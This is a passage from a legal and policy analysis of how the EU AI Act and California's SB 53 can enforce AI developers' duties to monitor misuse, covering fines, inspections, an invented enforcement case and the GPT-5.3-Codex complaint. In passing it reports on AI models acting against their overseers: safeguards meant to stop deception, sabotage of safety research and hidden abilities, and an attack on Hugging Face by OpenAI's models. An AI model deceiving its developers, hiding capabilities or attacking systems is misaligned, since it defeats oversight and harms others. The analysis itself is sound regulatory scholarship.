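Officials can avoid the problem because they don't have to use the power to switch off logging, and it extends only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. They could switch logging off when testing what the model can do and leave it on when testing whether anyone notices misuse.

Keeping a test secret is harder, because a request for access must state its purpose and reasons, which alerts the developer. If the developer also knows which accounts the testers use, it can assign its best reviewers to those accounts. A seeded test would be more convincing if the testers used ordinary paid accounts at times the developer did not know, and afterwards compared their record with the developer's flags.

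### Ordering changes and accepting promises

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission "request" measures from a developer. The word is polite, but Article 101 makes ignoring such a request punishable by a fine. The Commission can ask for three kinds of measure, where necessary and appropriate:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and the appointment of EU representatives;
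- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level;
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

The first item omits Article 55, which contains the duty to mitigate the risks of misuse. On a literal reading, the Commission can tell a developer to restart its monitoring to comply with Article 55 only after evaluating the model and finding a serious concern. Oddly, the text sets no such condition for a recall, the harshest measure available, though a court would surely expect the Commission to show that a recall was proportionate.

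The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but are not binding, suggest a broader power. The recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* states that "compliance with the obligations should be enforceable" through requests for measures, and it does not exclude Article 55. Christoph likewise describes Article 93 as a general power to make developers comply with their obligations. A court could use the recital to resolve an ambiguity, but a list that names two articles is fairly clear. The Commission would have a stronger legal basis if it evaluated the model first or directly fined the developer for breaching Article 55.

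The Commission can avoid this difficulty by negotiating. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle a case by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

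Commitments could be useful for monitoring because they can be more specific than the law. A developer might promise to have a person review every serious flag within a day, to pay for a seeded test each quarter and to send the AI Office the results. The AI Office could check whether the developer kept each promise, whereas the Code's call for "appropriate" monitoring is open to dispute. The main weakness is that Article 101 does not list breach of a binding commitment among the grounds for a fine. The implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen the case, but the Commission would then probably have to prove the original infringement.

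### Fines under Article 101

The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaches the relevant provisions of the Act, fails to answer a request for information or answers it falsely, ignores a measure under Article 93, or refuses access for an evaluation. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine in every case at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to developers with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

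Christoph also gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for developers that fail to comply with information requests or deny access for an evaluation. The text of Article 101 contradicts this. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, places the lower figure under Article 99(5), which covers false information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify products.

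The correction matters for monitoring because Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for false answers as for failing to monitor. If fines for false answers were capped at 1%, a developer that had stopped monitoring might calculate that lying about it risked a third of the fine for the failure itself.

When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and whether the fine is proportionate. It must also take into account commitments that the developer made under a code of practice, but the article does not specify whether these should raise or lower the fine. A signatory could argue for a lower fine because it volunteered for a stricter regime, while the Commission could argue for a higher one because the company knew exactly what it had promised to do.

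Article 101 also mentions "periodic penalty payments", which grow each day a company refuses to comply, but it does not expressly empower the Commission to impose them on model developers. A developer that stalls for six months therefore risks one fine at the end, the size of which may partly reflect the delay.

### The procedure before a fine

Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can order interim measures before completing a full case, including keeping a model off the market. The matter must be urgent, there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and an initial look at the evidence must suggest an infringement. A developer might challenge this power in court, since Articles 92, 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures and an implementing regulation is supposed to fill in details. If a developer had stopped monitoring, officials would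 also find it hard to show urgency unless they could point to misuse that was getting through.

To impose a fine, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to respond. Its written observations may run to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. If the developer asks to see the file, it always receives the documents that the preliminary findings cite, with business secrets removed.

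The five-year limit for imposing a fine starts on the day of a one-off breach, such as a false letter. If the breach continues, as a failure to monitor does, the limit starts on the day it ends, so a developer cannot escape a fine by prolonging the failure. The limit restarts when the Commission requests information, requests access for an evaluation, invites the developer to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings. It pauses while a challenge is before the Court of Justice. The Commission has a further five years to collect a fine once the decision is final.

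The Court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a developer that appeals risks a larger fine if its conduct looks worse in court than it did in the Commission's decision.

### Inspecting companies under Articles 75a to 75c

The second set of powers comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act. The regulation makes the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, with exceptions such as systems in regulated products, policing and finance. ChatGPT falls under this rule because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its model. The AI Office also supervises all AI systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. A national authority normally supervises a chatbot that a bank builds on Claude.

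For these systems, officials can enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records in any form, seal rooms and files, and ask staff for explanations and record the answers. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not question whether it is necessary.

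On-site inspections and staff interviews would provide evidence that a written request can't. An inspector who sees a queue of 4,000 unread flags need not rely on a lawyer's description of it. A reviewer asked on the spot why nobody has opened a flag since March has less time to prepare an answer than a legal department with a month to reply. McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations. Article 75a provides this right for inspections of systems, but the provisions on models do not.

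The power of entry applies only inside the EU. An American developer may have salespeople and lawyers in Dublin but its whole review team in San Francisco. Article 75a allows remote inspections, and an official in the Dublin office could ask an employee to open the review queue on a laptop. But if nobody in Dublin has permission to see the queue, officials may find very little.

The AI Office can also order a company to keep all data and documents that the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance. This may be its most useful power for enforcing monitoring duties, since a company may delete a conversation that its monitoring missed before anyone knows it was important. An order to keep every conversation would be hard to justify to the millions of innocent people who wrote them. A narrower order could cover flags, reviewers' decisions, the history of the thresholds and a random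 sample of other conversations.

Outside experts and auditors can help the AI Office with this supervision, and Article 75a does not require them to give a formal opinion on the company's compliance.

Article 75a also grants the powers that national product inspectors have under Article 14(4) of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, including the power to obtain product samples under a cover identity. Nobody has tested whether a paid chatbot account counts as a sample. If it does, officials could run seeded tests through accounts that the developer does not recognise, which would solve the secrecy problem with evaluations under Article 92.

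The AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses an inspection, gives incomplete answers during one, or breaks a binding commitment. For a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is about €270,000 a day.

| | Powers over models | Powers over systems |
|---|---|---|
| Main provisions | Articles 91 to 93 and 101 | Articles 75a to 75c |
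| Requests for information | The developer must answer | Voluntary if a "simple request", compulsory if a decision |
| Technical access | The model, including weights, code and hosting | The system, with explanations |
| Entry to offices | No | Yes, within the EU |
| Questions to staff in person | No | Yes, during an inspection |
| Orders to keep data | No | Yes |
| Daily penalties | No express power | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
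| Maximum fine for a false answer | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |
| Duty to publish a decision to fine | None in Article 101 | Yes |

The maximum fine for a false answer is lower for systems because Article 75c uses the tiers of Article 99. Those tiers, set out in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, reach 7% of turnover or €35 million for practices that the Act prohibits.

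The AI Act has its own voluntary "simple request", but it applies only to AI systems. The August letters had that title, but Mätzler reports that they went to developers of models and that some included questions about Article 55. Article 91 is therefore much more likely to be their legal basis.

The Commission is still writing the detailed procedure for cases about AI systems. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), it published draft rules on 12 October 2026 under which each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for imposing fines, up to a total of ten years. It planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year.

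### Using a system inspection in a case about the model

The AI Office could verify monitoring much more easily if it could use its inspection powers to enforce Article 55. The same company makes the model and the chatbot, and the same reviewers read the flags. But Article 75a grants these powers for supervising obligations "in relation to" AI systems, and the Act covers models in a separate part, with separate powers. If officials entered an office solely to check compliance with Article 55, the developer could argue with some force that they had used the wrong power.

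The AI Office therefore needs a genuine question about the system. Until recently, it would have struggled to find one that involved misuse monitoring. The Act's main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 and may not cover an ordinary chatbot. The rules on labelling AI-generated content have little to do with catching dangerous users.

Since 2 December 2026, however, the Act has prohibited companies from releasing systems that foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, unless the systems have reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recital on this prohibition lists "abuse detection mechanisms" among the possible safeguards. For companies that keep control of their system through a website or platform, it also mentions following up and reporting misuse. An inspection under this prohibition could legitimately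 examine classifiers, flags, reviewers and user bans.

On a plain reading of Article 75a, the AI Office could also use these findings in a case about the model. The article restricts information obtained through these powers to "the purpose of this Regulation", which means the whole AI Act, including both the ban on such systems and Article 55. For example, a staffing record that inspectors copied while investigating intimate images could also serve as evidence that nobody was reviewing flags about biological weapons.

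A developer would have several replies. Inspectors must announce the subject and purpose of their visit and may examine only material relevant to their tasks, so they would find it hard to justify opening the weapons queue during an inspection about images. Under the recitals, the AI Office also may not get around the limits on its specific powers by relying on a related general one. That passage concerns powers the Office borrows from product safety law, so it does not settle the matter, but a developer could argue that the same principle should apply between systems and models.

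The safest course would be for the Commission to use what it learns in the inspection to decide which records to request. If a manager tells inspectors that the company dissolved its whole review team in March, the Commission can use Article 91 to request the team's staffing records since January. The developer must supply them, and the Commission will have obtained them under the right power for the model case.

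Officials have less freedom to use information gathered under other EU laws. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which also makes it subject to that law's audits. But the recitals to the 2026 amendments allow officials to use information from one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so OpenAI could refuse.

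Many customers use a model through an API to build their own products, and even a lawful inspection might not cover how the developer monitors them. The developer could argue that it sells these customers access to a model and does not provide an AI system, so Article 75a does not apply. The AI Office might then have only its powers over models when it oversees the API.

### An invented case

Suppose that a developer called Larkmoor has an annual turnover of €2 billion and runs a chatbot on its own model, which counts as a model with systemic risk. In its safety report, Larkmoor promises that a person will read every serious flag about weapons within a day. In March 2027 it moves the reviewers who did this to another product, so the classifiers keep running but nobody reads what they flag.

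In May the AI Office sends a request for information and asks how Larkmoor monitors use. A lawyer copies the paragraph about human review from the old safety report. The lawyer doesn't know about the change in March and doesn't check with anyone. Answering without checking may well be negligence, which is enough for a fine. Larkmoor's monitoring is probably inadequate, and now it has also given the Commission a false answer.

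A former reviewer contacts the AI Office in June. The Office sends a second request, for a numbered list of this year's flags, then picks fifty and asks for their full files. The files from January and February all end with a reviewer's decision, while those from April onwards all end with the classifier's score. With these dates and the May letter, the Commission has most of what it needs to prove that the answer was false.

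The breach of Article 55 is harder to prove. Larkmoor argues that its classifiers have improved so much that it no longer needs human review. The AI Office consults the Board and starts an evaluation, with logging left on. Its experts send 200 harmless imitations of weapons requests through ordinary accounts. The classifiers miss 50 of them (25%) and flag the other 150, but no reviewer opens any of the flagged requests, and every account stays active.

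Larkmoor offers to settle by restoring the team within a month and paying for an independent seeded test every quarter. If the Commission accepted, it would get working monitoring sooner than through a fine that Larkmoor contested, along with regular figures on what the monitoring misses. But other developers might conclude that they can escape punishment for a false answer by apologising well. In this example, the Commission decides that the false answer is too serious to settle and opens proceedings.

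In October the Commission sends its preliminary findings. Larkmoor's outside lawyers read the file, and the company submits its observations within the 21 days allowed. It admits the error and blames a copying mistake. The Commission can fine it up to €60 million, which is 3% of its turnover. Article 101 is unclear about whether that maximum applies to each breach separately or to two breaches in one decision combined. Larkmoor's quick correction would probably lower the fine, and the Court could later change the amount.

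If the former reviewer had stayed silent, the Commission could still have punished the false answer until May 2032. The five-year limit for punishing the missing reviews would not have started until Larkmoor resumed reviewing.

Larkmoor would have been safer, at least for a while, if it had told the truth in May. With no false answer to punish, the Commission would have had to argue that monitoring without human review breached Article 55. It would have needed the evaluation to make that case, and Larkmoor could have disputed how realistic the 200 imitations were.

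### Who would do the work

Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* counted 36 people in July in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, which is probably the same unit. McNeil reported at the end of July that the AI Office was adding 38 people. According to Uuk's summary of a *New York Times* article, the safety unit still had about 40 people in late September, so the new staff had either not started or joined other units.

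About forty people might be enough to send letters and read the replies. Seeded tests, case files and evaluations for several developers at once would take far more work, and monitoring is only one of the subjects the unit has to cover. The 2026 amendments also made the AI Office responsible for a large group of AI systems. Christoph warned in May that this would strain the office further, and cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

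Politicians have made the same complaint. Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups wrote to the Commission in May that the Office's resources did not match its tasks, according to The Next Web. Axel Voss, a German conservative and an ally of the Commission's president, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, Uuk reports. The amended Act requires that the AI Office receive "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it guarantees no particular sum.

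The Next Web reported in July that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had also struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. At that time the Office could only request access, but since August developers that refuse have risked a fine. The Office can threaten fines without hiring anyone.

By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine under Article 101. Four months is a short time for such a case. The EU began applying the Digital Services Act to the largest platforms in August 2023 and opened proceedings against X within months, but Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The AI Office has fewer staff and less experience than the team that ran those cases. Fining American companies also carries political risk, and McNeil reported that recent antitrust fines had irked President Trump.

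The public might not learn of a fine immediately. The AI Office must publish its decisions about AI systems, including the company's name and the penalty, but for models Article 101 requires the Commission only to inform the AI Board "as appropriate". The Commission would have good reason to publicise a first fine, because a secret one would not deter other companies, but it could settle a smaller case about a late or incomplete answer with little publicity.

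## California's penalties under SB 53 and the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

California enforces SB 53 by suing developers for civil penalties, and what it can sue over depends heavily on what the developer promised in its frontier AI framework. The law gives state officials no power to test a developer's model or inspect its offices. The Attorney General can subpoena records under general investigative powers, but in practice someone has to give the office a reason to investigate.

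### Grounds for a penalty

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer can owe a penalty on four grounds:

- it fails to publish a required document or send it to the state, or the document falls short of what the law requires;
- it makes a false or misleading statement of a kind the law prohibits;
- it fails to report a critical safety incident;
- it fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

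The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and can be up to $1 million. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, though a victim's family or a watchdog group can send the office evidence.

A "large" developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and belongs to a corporate group that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company that trains an equally powerful model must still report incidents, but section 22757.15 sets no penalty if it does not. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI was the only publicly known large developer in late January 2026. If a company keeps its computing power secret, the Attorney General may first have to prove that the law applies to it.

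Lawmakers weakened SB 53 to satisfy opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the last days before the bill passed. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

### False statements and good faith

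SB 53 bans any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about following their frameworks. A statement is material, roughly, if it is important enough to affect a reasonable person's judgement.

The exception for honest mistakes applies only if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a head of safety tells a journalist that staff review every serious flag. If last month's internal report supported this, the exception probably applies even if the report was wrong. If the head of safety had never checked, the statement might be sincere but still unreasonable.

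The exception covers only statements. If a developer honestly misreads its own framework and breaks it, the section provides a defence to the charge of making a false statement but not to the charge of breaking the framework. Its honesty could still reduce the penalty, because the amount depends on severity.

### What the state would have to prove about monitoring

SB 53 requires monitoring mainly when a developer promises it in its framework, so the state's chance of winning a case depends on the wording of that promise.

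OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53, is vague about monitoring. OpenAI writes that it relies on various techniques to identify whether a model needs further safety measures, including "post-launch monitoring tools (classifiers, automated detection, human review, and investigations)". The framework sets no number of reviewers, no deadline and no share of traffic that the tools must cover. The Attorney General would have to show something close to total neglect to prove a breach, because a company that ran one classifier and had two people read the results could say it relied on classifiers and human review.

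The framework also says that OpenAI has "measures in place to monitor for and report on potential AI safety incidents" and handles those incidents "as appropriate" under the procedures in a separate incident response plan. The Attorney General could subpoena that plan and argue that breaking it also breaks the framework. OpenAI could reply that "as appropriate" left it free to depart from the procedures.

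OpenAI has been much more specific in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, which describes an "always-on" monitor with two stages. A fast classifier first picks out text about cybersecurity, using a threshold set to catch at least 90% of it. A slower reasoning model then checks whether the text is dangerous enough to block. On a deliberately difficult test set labelled by experts, the second stage caught 77.8% of dangerous user prompts and 88.8% of dangerous answers. It might catch a larger share in ordinary traffic, because the test set included tricks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor.

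The Attorney General could check these statements against records. The threshold setting and the labelled test would show whether the first stage caught 90% of cybersecurity text, and system logs would show whether the monitor was always on. If OpenAI had set the threshold to catch 70%, the state could show that the 90% figure was false without needing an expert to define "appropriate" monitoring.

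But the specific passage is in a system card, and the framework contains only the vague one. The state would therefore have to rely on the ban on false statements, which is a harder case. It would have to show that the statement was material and that it was false when OpenAI made it, and OpenAI could claim good faith. If OpenAI described the monitor accurately in February and switched it off two months later, the description would not have been false when made. A promise in a framework, by contrast, binds the company as long as it remains in effect.

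A false statement about OpenAI's cybersecurity monitor might also not be a statement about catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. The law limits "catastrophic risk" to a few ways in which a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons counts, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. LawAI points out that this excludes any attack directed by a person, however large. OpenAI's monitor mostly looks for people using the model for hacking.

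The framework covers more than the statute does. OpenAI also wrote it to satisfy the EU's Code of Practice, so it includes human-directed cyberattacks and the manipulation of public opinion. For manipulation, OpenAI says monitoring after release may be a better safeguard than testing before it. The Attorney General could argue that the whole document is binding because the penalty provision refers to a developer's "own frontier AI framework" and OpenAI calls this document its framework under California law. OpenAI could answer that the statute defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk, and that the rest of the document is there to satisfy the EU code. A case about monitoring for would-be bioweapon makers would be the safest, since both the statute and the framework cover it.

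### The incentive to promise little

A developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic did this. Anthropic had a detailed voluntary policy, but shortly before SB 53 took effect it published a separate, less detailed document to comply with the law. According to Gallagher, that document defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The article appeared in a publication of The Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against such practices, so its description is hardly neutral.

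OpenAI also has two documents, and it keeps the older one, the Preparedness Framework, for cases where "our internal practices go beyond current legal requirements". If OpenAI makes its most demanding promises only there, the Attorney General may be unable to enforce them as framework commitments under SB 53, although a false statement about keeping them could still be illegal.

Gallagher reports that Dean Ball, a policy analyst who supports the law, thinks it is arguably a strength that SB 53 prescribes so little, since the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to write good standards. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that outpaces detailed rules. These are good reasons for lawmakers not to fix a classifier threshold in a statute, but weaker reasons for letting a company avoid naming any threshold,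 because the company could choose its own threshold and change it later.

Another reply is that the public can see when a company weakens its promises, because a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that deleted a promise of human review would have to explain the deletion to journalists and customers. But this does little about a company whose framework was vague from the start, since it never made a specific promise that it would have to delete.

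California may still be able to require more detail in frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats the level of detail as one of the choices the state faces in implementing SB 53. The Attorney General could argue that a single sentence about "human review" has too little detail to count as the description of mitigations that the law requires. That case would be about the document itself, under the first ground for a penalty, and the state could bring it without seeing any logs.

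Detailed promises also have a drawback. If a safeguard becomes compulsory once a model is dangerous enough, the company has a reason to find that the model is not yet that dangerous. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said its strict commitments created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. The first public dispute under SB 53 was about a company's finding that its model was not dangerous enough to require a safeguard.

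### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was capable enough to warrant that rating, but could not rule it out.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. They concern the model's own behaviour, particularly when OpenAI uses it on a large scale inside the company, rather than misuse by customers. But the complaint tested the same legal duty that would apply to a promise to monitor for misuse.

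OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said its framework required the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, and its internal Safety Advisory Group had agreed, based on tests that measure autonomy indirectly.

The two sides disagreed more about what the framework meant than about the facts. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had monitored its own staff's use of such models for five months, but that this monitoring happened after the fact and so did not protect against harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". If the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI had nearly conceded that they were not in place.

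OpenAI acknowledged that the existing wording was "ambiguous" and could lead readers to think that any model with high cybersecurity risk needed the safeguards. It promised to clarify this in a future version. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have fixed the wording before releasing the model.

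A court could reasonably rule either way. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and OpenAI alone wrote the framework. But they are also reluctant to punish someone for breaking an unclear rule. If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, the state would then have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy, which would be difficult because OpenAI says it has no robust test for it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, which suggests but doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

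The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public since. The state's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI followed a later event, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

After that attack in July, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards, Fortune (2026) reported. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that The Midas Project alleged at least three further violations in September. OpenAI's new framework sorts each kind of risk into three tiers, but the company had published no tier for any major model since May, including its latest, GPT-6 Astra. It had instead published assessments under the Preparedness Framework, which The Midas Project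 says did not cover loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied.

This later allegation may be easier to prove. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the risk assessments it carries out under its framework, and of their results, so the question is whether the system cards include them. OpenAI could point out that its framework says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", or argue that its other assessments serve the same purpose. The episode also partly eases the worry about vague frameworks, since even a general document contained something specific enough for an outsider to check.

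### Why outsiders could not spot a monitoring lapse this way

The Midas Project found the GPT-5.3-Codex issue by reading OpenAI's published documents. The conduct OpenAI described in the system card did not seem to match the rule in its framework.

Gallagher gives a clearer example from before SB 53 took effect. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a rule that it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. A week later it released one that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Outsiders could see the problem without access to xAI's computers because the company had published both numbers.

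Outsiders can't check a developer's monitoring by comparing its framework with a second document. A developer publishes its system card before or when it releases a model, so the card can describe only planned or tested monitoring. If the company moved its reviewers to other work three months later, neither document would change. Customers might notice fewer bans, but nothing else. Even a published fall in bans would be ambiguous, because misuse might have declined.

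SB 53 could support a comparison if a developer promised in its framework to publish monthly figures on flags, reviews and delays. Outsiders would then notice a missing report, and a false figure could bring a penalty, but outsiders would still have to trust the figures. Without such a promise, someone inside the company has to give the state this information.

### What reaches the state without an investigation

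Developers have to send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's disaster response. The reporting section, as published on CounselStack, requires the agency's form to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The public can also report incidents, but the agency is required to review only the developers' reports.

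These reports will rarely reveal poor monitoring, because few cases of misuse qualify. Most categories of critical safety incident concern stolen models or models that escape control or deceive their developers. Misuse qualifies only when a catastrophic risk has caused harm. A user who spends months trying to get help with a nerve agent and gives up does not trigger a report, even if the monitoring missed every attempt. The shooting in Tumbler Ridge would not trigger one either, because it was far below the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries and did not involve any of the listed dangers. The categories for escaped models are also narrow. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said in August that California's rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

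Large developers also send the agency summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, normally every three months. These summaries could have been relevant to the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, which was about internal use. They don't have to mention customers, so they offer little help in checking whether developers monitor for misuse.

Whistleblowers are much more useful. According to LawAI, all employees have protection when they report a violation of SB 53 to the Attorney General, including a failure to follow the framework. Employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents also have the right to report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even when nobody has broken the law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process, update these employees on their reports each month, and inform the company's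 board every quarter.

A vague framework also weakens this protection. A reviewer might know that nobody has opened the queue of biological weapons flags since March. If the developer has promised in its framework to review flags within a day, the reviewer can report a plain violation. If it has promised only "human review", the reviewer has to judge whether the neglect breaks the law or creates a danger large enough to count as catastrophic, and may stay quiet rather than risk losing a job over the answer.

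These provisions do not protect contractors. The bill originally covered them, but lawmakers removed them late in the process. Partly because of this change, Winshell (2025) calls the protections an illusion in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. If a company hires an outside firm to read flagged conversations, the first people to see a backlog may be contractors, who would lack protection if they reported it. Even for employees, the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. Employees can also sue for damages, which probably deters companies more.

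The public will see only summaries of incident and whistleblower reports. California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first annual summary of critical safety incidents. The Attorney General must publish a similar summary of whistleblower reports starting on the same date. Both summaries combine cases and remove names, so readers will not learn which company's models were involved, as CalMatters (2025) noted. The underlying reports are exempt from the state's public records law. A journalist could learn, for example, that four employees complained in 2026, but not whether any of them worked on monitoring.

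*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger AI laws, concludes that the state has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and will have to rely on media reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. That seems right for monitoring, but anyone with internet access can do much of the verification for documents that a company must publish.

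### Would the penalties deter anyone?

As a made-up example, suppose a developer that cares only about money saves $20 million a year by not monitoring its models for misuse. A penalty would deter it only if the size of the penalty, multiplied by the probability of having to pay it, exceeds $20 million.

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so even if California were certain to catch the company, it would need to prove at least 20 violations and win the full amount for each to cancel out the $20 million saving. The EU caps fines at 3% of turnover, or $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, so a chance of about 3.3% of being caught and fined the maximum would cancel out the same saving.

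| Rule | Maximum penalty | Probability at which it equals the $20 million saving |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Impossible |
| SB 53, 20 violations | $20 million | 100% |
| SB 53, 365 violations | $365 million | 5.5% |
| SB 53 with its earlier $10 million cap, 20 violations | $200 million | 10% |
| EU cap of 3% on a turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | 3.3% |

The probability of a penalty is likely to be low, because someone has to notice the lapse and the state then has to prove it. If there is a 10% chance that an employee tells the Attorney General and a 50% chance that the state then wins, the developer faces a 5% risk of a penalty. At that risk, it would take 400 violations, each penalized at the full amount if proven, for the expected penalties in California to match the saving. The maximum EU fine would have an expected cost of $30 million, so it would deter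 the developer.

Delay makes the problem worse, because if the state takes three years to discover the lapse, the developer will have saved $60 million. But companies also worry about victims' lawsuits, their reputation and staff who might resign in protest, so the arithmetic probably describes OpenAI less well than it would a little-known company. The European figure also assumes the maximum fine, which the Commission might not impose.

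The table shows that how a court counts violations could matter more than the cap. Section 22757.15 does not define a violation. Suppose a developer promises that a person will read every serious flag within a day, then leaves 4,000 flags unread over 90 days. A court could treat this as one broken promise, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. It could also count each day, for a maximum of $90 million, or each flag, for a maximum of $4 billion.

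The developer would say that the law penalises a failure "to comply with its own frontier AI framework", which seems to describe a single violation however long the failure lasts. The Attorney General would reply that a cap "per violation" makes sense only if there can be several, and that a company should not pay the same for a failure lasting an afternoon as for one lasting a year. California courts have counted violations of older consumer-protection laws in different ways, including by the number of people a company misled. Those laws set much lower penalties per violation, so a judge might hesitate to multiply $1 million by 4,000. The judge could also accept a high count and set a small amount for each violation, since the penalty has to reflect severity.

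Unreported incidents and missing documents are easier to count, because each is naturally one violation. If The Midas Project's count of three violations in September is correct, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. Counting monitoring failures flag by flag would require a promise about individual flags, and OpenAI's framework does not contain one.

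## Mandatory audits: dropped in California, required of large platforms in Europe

A yearly audit would let California discover monitoring failures without waiting for an employee or a journalist to report them. In an independent audit, an outside body examines a company against set criteria and gives an opinion. California's legislature passed a bill with such a requirement in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. An Assembly committee added a weaker version to SB 53 in July 2025, and lawmakers removed it about six weeks later. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Those companies have duties similar to misuse monitoring, so their audits offer some evidence of what an audit requirement could achieve.

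### The audit in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the vetoed bill known as SB 1047, would have required AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2026. It covered developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train.

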